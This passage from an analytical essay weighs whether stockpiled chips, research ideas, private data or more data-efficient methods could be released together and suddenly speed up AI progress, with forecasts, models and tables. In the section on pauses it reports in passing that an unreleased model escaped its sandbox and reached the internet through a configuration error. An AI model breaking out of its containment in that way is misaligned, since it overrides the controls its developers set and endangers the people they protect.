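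He also considered technologies under legal restrictions. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing in general improved. He couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of alcohol, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost. Supporters of nuclear power hope lighter regulation would cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. They don't expect costs to fall to the level they would have reached by now if the decline of the 1960s had continued.

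Optical cables come closest to a three-way release. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but the step from the third generation to the fourth needed three at once. Needing several changes together delayed that step. It then brought faster growth, which returned capacity to its earlier trend but gave no lasting lead over it. Heninger excluded this case because the delay came from the technology itself, but it is still useful for studying coincident releases.

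In the LessWrong thread *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a participant proposed aircraft carriers as another example. Treaties limited battleships between the world wars while aircraft improved, and the United States then built carriers very quickly. Heninger checked total naval tonnage and found a possible overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He didn't trust the data, which seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Also, the Second World War would have led to a lot of shipbuilding even without the treaties.

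### Whether AI would behave differently

A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI may instead be limited by computation, which could keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, a lack of overhangs in other technologies is weak evidence about AI.

Heninger had already partly answered this. AI developers are among the main buyers of graphics chips, so a ban on AI progress would reduce funding for better chips, whereas fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines. Investors and skilled people might also leave the field, and governments rarely lift a ban completely. But a pause on training more capable models might allow companies to keep running existing ones, and they would still want cheaper chips for that.

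We can roughly estimate the hardware part of the objection. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, it will rise 7.3-fold over a five-year pause. That equals about nine months of progress at the earlier pace, when effective compute grew 15-fold a year. If weaker demand slows the improvement to 20% a year, the rise is 2.5-fold, or about four months of progress. Larger budgets after the pause could add to this.

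In the LessWrong thread, the participant who proposed the naval case argued that specialised chips, better test environments and software tools would also accumulate during a pause, and that everything would come into use when it ended. A common trigger like this is a better reason than chance to expect the releases to coincide. But the participant still expected AI to be less advanced after the pause than it would have been without one.

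### How little the AI cases can tell us

The four AI cases from 2012 to 2024 are a very small sample, and it isn't clear how many count as three-way coincidences. By a strict standard, none do, because developers either adopted the inputs over several years or, with AlphaFold 2, needed only modest hardware. By a looser standard, AlexNet and o1 might count, since each brought a method, a dataset and more computation into serious use in one system.

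A small count of random events is compatible with a range of average rates. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists the 95% limits of that range. For one observed event, the true average could be from 0.03 to 5.57. Dividing the limits by the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 gives a range of yearly rates, which the table shows as average times between coincidences.

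| Coincidences counted | Average time between them | Fits once in 330 years? | Fits once in 40 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 years or more | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 2.5 to 550 years | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1.9 to 58 years | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1.4 to 13 years | No | No |

A count of zero or one coincidence fits both the independent-release model and the common-trigger model. Two coincidences would be evidence against independent releases at the invented rates. The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because later AI cases built on earlier ones and because the period was chosen to begin with a famous event, AlexNet. If the period begins in 1986 instead, two coincidences in 40 years imply an average gap of 5.5 to 165 years, which still excludes a gap of 330 years.

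Even then, a common trigger wouldn't be the only explanation. If large releases of each kind happen once in five years instead of once in ten, independent releases coincide about once in 42 years, almost exactly as often as in the model with the trigger. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a separate count of the large releases that happened alone.

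## Releases that could still coincide

Chance alone is unlikely to bring three large releases together, but as of December 2026 there are four candidates for a common cause:

1. A pause in training ends, and laboratories use the chips, ideas and data that piled up during it.
2. Automated research works through a backlog of ideas while computing power grows.
3. Laboratories get access to private data, such as company records, and train on it with reinforcement learning and new chips.
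4. Someone finds a learning method that needs far less data and runs it on existing clusters.

The list is ordered by how likely several stocks are to come into use within about a year of one another, starting with the most likely. The last candidate could bring the largest gain.

### The end of a pause

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for American government support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September.

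Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because one of them had used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October with tighter security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic then said that the main training run for its next top model, planned for November, would not begin until January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

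Chips pile up during a pause on large training runs if companies keep buying them, and better methods pile up if researchers keep running small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. The table shows what a one-year pause would leave behind, assuming that methods normally improve 3-fold a year and effective compute grows 15-fold.

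| During the pause | Size of the stock | Ordinary progress it equals | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods grow at full speed | 9.9-fold | 10 months | 2 months behind the old trend |
| Methods improve at half speed | 5.7-fold | 8 months | 4 months behind |
| Only chips grow | 3.3-fold | 5 months | 7 months behind |

The laboratory ends up behind the old trend in every row, because its stocks grow no faster during the pause than they did before. But it could get up to ten months of progress from its first large training run, which would give everyone else less time to adjust. Six weeks at full speed would leave a stock worth about five weeks of progress. Anthropic's stock is probably smaller, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects its continuing small-scale research to make up for only part of the delay, and dozens of engineers have moved from improving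 capabilities to safety and related work.

The gains from chips and methods should roughly multiply. Scale-dependent methods could push the interaction ratio above 1, but researchers would have trouble recognising them in small experiments, so fewer of them should accumulate during a pause on large runs.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a reason to worry more than this arithmetic suggests. Its author measures capability by adding the logarithms of three things: money spent on training, computation per dollar and software efficiency. Each has a fixed pool of possible gains that developers gradually use up. When capability reaches a set level, AI can do most research and progress becomes explosive. The speed at that moment comes from adding up, for all three pools:

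initial size × share still unused × fraction of the remainder used per year

The level that sets off explosive progress is fixed, so using less of one source of gains beforehand means using more of another. Suppose reaching that level takes six orders of magnitude from money and software together, normally three from each. If a pause holds software back, money might have to supply four and software only two. That would leave an additional order of magnitude of software gains for AI researchers to find very quickly.

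Money also affects how quickly those researchers work, because a laboratory can run copies of the finished model on its training cluster. The author assumes that 100 times the spending allows 10 times as many copies. Because the copies produce similar ideas, having 10 times as many makes research only about 3.2 (√10) times as fast.

The author then simulated developers using up the spending pool three times as fast before the explosive phase. Top speed rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the effect of additional copies, and from 24 to 52 with it. The author expects a pause on software progress to have a similar effect but didn't simulate one.

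The numbers are illustrative. The author spent 33 hours on the post, chose several values arbitrarily and set others so that explosive progress would start around 2040. If spending would reach its maximum before then anyway, raising it early doesn't change the top speed. A commenter also objected to treating the spending pool as fixed, because spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years. The model leaves out the main purpose of a pause, which is the safety work people do in the extra time.

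The model may even support the kind of pause that Anthropic announced. Small experiments continue while the large run is on hold, so the pause slows spending more than it slows software progress. By the author's reasoning, that should leave less software progress for the explosive phase, unless the company rushes to catch up on spending afterwards.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* contrasts limits on computing power or automated research with rules that make laboratories test finished models for longer before release. A constant six-month delay would make every model arrive six months late, so users would see a jump only if the rule ended and several generations came out together. The delay could also slow Chinese laboratories, which ChinaTalk places six to seven months behind and which learn much from American models.

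An early sign of a real overhang would be that the first training run after a pause is much larger than the last run before it and produces a model that scores well above the pre-pause trend. Anthropic's run in January will be a small test. This candidate ranks first because the trigger exists and would release several stocks together, though pauses as short as those of 2026 can store up only weeks of progress.

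### Automated research and a backlog of ideas

Researchers have more ideas than they have the time and computing power to test. AI agents that can write code, run experiments and read the results might work through this backlog quickly, and each improvement they find would apply to a growing supply of chips. The size of the backlog is hard to estimate because many of the ideas won't work.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this process would keep speeding up even if laboratories added no more people or computation. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if:

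return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

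They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point.

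The result is sensitive to assumptions that nobody outside the laboratories can check:

| Assumption | Return per index point |
|---|---|
| Fourfold speedup, spread over 16 points | 9% |
| Twofold speedup, spread over 16 points | 4% |
| Fourfold speedup, all within the last 8 points | 19% |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which favours the second row. They also think the return has been rising, which favours the third. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. METR thinks AI assistance caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which also suggests a rising return.

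The threshold could be higher than 15%, though. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training computation stopped growing, because some methods only help in larger runs. That would halve the return to research and raise the threshold to about 31%.

Feedback can make a release larger even below the threshold. At a 9% return, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself, so each gain leads to further gains 0.6 times as large (k = 0.6 in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor). The total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 times the original gain, measured in orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in training computation would eventually raise effective compute by about 10^2.5, or 300-fold. This assumes that the return stays at 9% and that ideas don't run out, and the full effect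 could take many years.

METR (2026) tested directly how far agents can get through a backlog. Its researchers used NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. They defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which it and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

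Two experienced contributors told METR that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had agents start from a record set in March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, and METR judged that the contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of their contributions. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000.

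At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of only about 1.2%. The Decoder compares the horizons with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the contest. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. METR thinks a better setup would make them cheaper, but doubts this would raise the largest improvement the agents could reach, because their progress had almost stopped.

METR uses apple picking to explain why a laboratory can't simply run such an agent twice. An agent that can reach only the low branches quickly picks them bare, leaving nothing for a second agent. People are slower but can climb. In this picture, a new generation of agents releases part of the backlog soon after it arrives, then slows down until a better generation can reach higher.

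Cunningham and colleagues call such periods "growth spurts". They can also happen when AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each take half the computation. If AI makes one stage ten times as efficient, total computation falls to 55%, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Even an unlimited improvement in that stage would only double efficiency. Making both stages ten times as efficient gives a tenfold gain, so the interaction ratio is 10 ÷ (1.8 × 1.8), or about 3. Automated research would therefore gain far more from two kinds of progress together than from either alone.

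METR's test left out the models that came after Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessors. It also measured agents working alone, although researchers who use agents may get further than either could separately. NanoGPT is tiny and easy to test ideas on, while an idea for a frontier model may take millions of dollars of computation to test.

In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast and the survey's could both be right, since a system might build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

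The best early sign would be agents whose progress no longer flattens as their budgets grow. Eventually their curve might not cross the human one at any budget, and the expenditure horizon would be undefined. Another sign would be a measured return above 15% per index point, especially if laboratories reported it from controlled experiments rather than surveys. This candidate ranks second because the release has already begun and chips are growing alongside it, but the evidence so far points to a series of spurts rather than one large release.

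### Company records, video and robot data

Laboratories have already used much of the public web, but companies hold emails, drafts, designs and records of decisions that no model has been trained on. Workers also do many things that nobody records. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes data quantity (more of what a laboratory already has) from quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (examples of new skills). Private data matters most for coverage. A finished spreadsheet on the web, for example, doesn't show how an accountant built it.

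There are few estimates of this stock's total size. Cunningham and colleagues found few estimates even of how much laboratories spend on data. In an example from Forethought, 1,000 people in one occupation would record their screens and wear cameras for four months, giving AI more than 300 years of experience in that job.

This would be valuable but not large by the standards of language models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language from birth to adulthood. At that rate, 333 years comes to about 3.7 billion tokens. Recording 1,000 occupations would give 3.7 trillion, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The video would add far more, but today's methods might not extract much from it. Patel points out that companies have collected millions of hours of robot demonstrations,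 but robots still can't do complex, open-ended work.

Laboratories can use such data for reinforcement learning by turning real work into practice tasks that a program can check. This makes data and chips complements. Patel notes that one common training method makes a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 tasks and enough chips for 500 attempts at each. With ten times the chips and no new tasks, it can make 5,000 attempts at each, but most of them will teach the model little. With ten times the tasks and no new chips, it can make only 50 attempts at each, which may be too few to find a correct answer to the hard ones. With ten times both, it can train on 10,000 tasks as thoroughly as before.

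The gain may still not spread far. If skills learned through reinforcement learning generalise poorly, records from insurance offices will improve AI's work in insurance and little else. Data from different industries would then increase the number of jobs AI can do without making it much better at any particular one.

Records of human work can also raise a model only towards the level of the best workers, because going further requires better examples than anyone has produced. The Forethought paper says AI could create such examples by spending longer on each problem or by practising on tasks with checkable answers, but that this would probably be harder than collecting what people already know. Releasing human records would therefore bring a large part of its gain only once.

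Companies' ownership of their data makes a sudden release unlikely. They often depend on knowledge that their competitors lack, and AI suppliers currently attract them by promising never to train on their data. Forethought's author expects two kinds of deal to change this. A laboratory could pay a company more than its expected future profits, perhaps in shares, because the data would be worth more if used across the whole economy. Or it could train a separate model that only that company may use. The second deal protects the company's advantage but prevents the laboratory from combining data across firms, so the model learns more slowly.

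Either deal could fail. Managers may want to keep running their own business, employees may resist training their replacements, and there may be legal limits on using customers' data. But if one company in an industry gains a large advantage from AI, its competitors will have a strong reason to follow. Several releases might then happen close together in that industry, years before they happen in others.

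Signs of a larger release would include exclusive data deals with major employers, rapidly rising payments for recordings of ordinary work, and large improvements on jobs with little public data. This candidate ranks third because it depends on thousands of separate decisions. Chips and practice tasks strengthen each other, but laboratories will probably get the data piece by piece and use each piece soon after it arrives.

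### A method that learns from far less data

Patel thinks the largest unused potential is in learning efficiency. He estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming they hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as much data, and training one on 200 trillion uses a million times as much. Teenagers learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's whole previous experience of the physical world as training.

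He answers three common objections:

- **Evolution has already trained the brain.** The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a frontier model, which take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution supplied good learning rules, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime.
- **People also see and touch things.** Counting the senses raises a childhood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which shrinks the gap to between a hundredfold and perhaps 20,000-fold. But blind and deaf people develop the same general intelligence with much less sensory data.
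- **Larger models need less data.** In the Chinchilla law, even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed for a given error only about tenfold. The constants used earlier give a factor of 8.5 for any model with the best balance of size and data.

The last answer is the best supported because it follows from the formula, but it applies only to methods with the same law. As Patel points out, a different learning method might have a different one.

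Critics disagree about what the comparison measures. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts the number but describes it as "measuring the wrong loop". A Forethought piece points out that a trained model already learns much more efficiently from material in its prompt than it did during training, so it may be fairer to compare an adult learning a new job with a trained model reading its instructions. Patel replies to a similar argument that educated people don't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language, while trained models still need huge numbers of examples for each new skill.

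Laboratories already have the clusters and the text, as with the new paradigm that Byrnes expects. Patel's gap concerns data, but Byrnes also expects enormous savings in computation.

Under the Chinchilla law, a method that learns as much from one token as current methods do from 1,000 would multiply effective compute by 1,000, as long as each token took no more computation to process. That equals 2.6 years of ordinary progress. Closing a millionfold gap in data efficiency would equal about five years. If the method needed 100 times as much computation per token, the thousandfold gain would shrink to tenfold. This is a real possibility, because the ensembles that Kim and colleagues tested saved data by using more computation.

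The method would be a strong complement to chips when text is scarce. In the earlier example, a laboratory that had run out of text gained only 18-fold from 100 times as much computing power. A thousandfold saving in data would give a 1,000-fold gain on its own and a 100,000-fold gain with the new chips, so the interaction ratio is 100,000 ÷ (18 × 1,000), or about 5.6. More text would be a substitute for the method. A laboratory that could teach its models everything they needed from a small part of the web would gain little from another archive of similar pages, though it could still gain from data about new skills.

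Progress might come in smaller steps, like the fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues found. Closing a millionfold gap would take nearly nine such steps, each equal to about seven months of ordinary progress. In that case, laboratories would use their clusters and data gradually, without any large release.

The clearest early sign would be a model that matched a much larger competitor after training on a thousandth of the text, with little extra computation per token. A robot that learned to use unfamiliar equipment within hours, as people can, would suggest that the method works outside language. Another sign would be falling demand for expert-written examples while models kept improving.

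This candidate ranks last because it depends on a discovery that nobody has yet demonstrated. Patel sees no clear evidence that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years, and Forethought's author is also unsure. The brain's example gives little idea of when someone will work out how to match its data efficiency on a computer.

### How one release could lead to the next

The four candidates may not stay separate. Laboratories plan to automate AI research first and then use it to find a method that learns from less data. Forethought's author describes how AI could improve at research inside a data centre, find an efficient learning method, and then need only a few months of recordings to learn ordinary jobs. The author guesses that in competitive industries, AI could learn most work within a year of the rapid progress in research.

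In that case, a single trigger would bring the backlog of ideas, the existing clusters and the private data into use. This is the most serious argument that the releases could coincide in the future, and people dispute nearly every step of it.

The first disagreement is about whether AI can find the method. AI systems learned current techniques from millions of human explanations and examples. No such collection exists for techniques they invent themselves, so they may understand those less well than they understand the Transformer. The Forethought paper predicts that laboratories will overcome this by generating examples, at some cost. Patel leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can find a more efficient way to learn.

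Progress can still accelerate if every stage takes longer by the same proportion. For example, if three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still faster than the last. Forethought's author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. A shortage of computation for scale-dependent methods could slow progress more.

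People also disagree about whether a method found in a data centre would work elsewhere. Trained models often fail at unfamiliar tasks, but learning methods usually transfer better. The method behind AlphaZero worked for both chess and Go, and the Transformer works on images and sound as well as text. Cunningham and colleagues still consider it plausible that AI will improve rapidly at tasks with quick, checkable results while remaining much weaker at messier work. They expect political opposition to matter too, and cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance.

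Even if every link holds, the releases might not coincide. A laboratory might find an efficient method within months of automating research and then spend years negotiating for company data.
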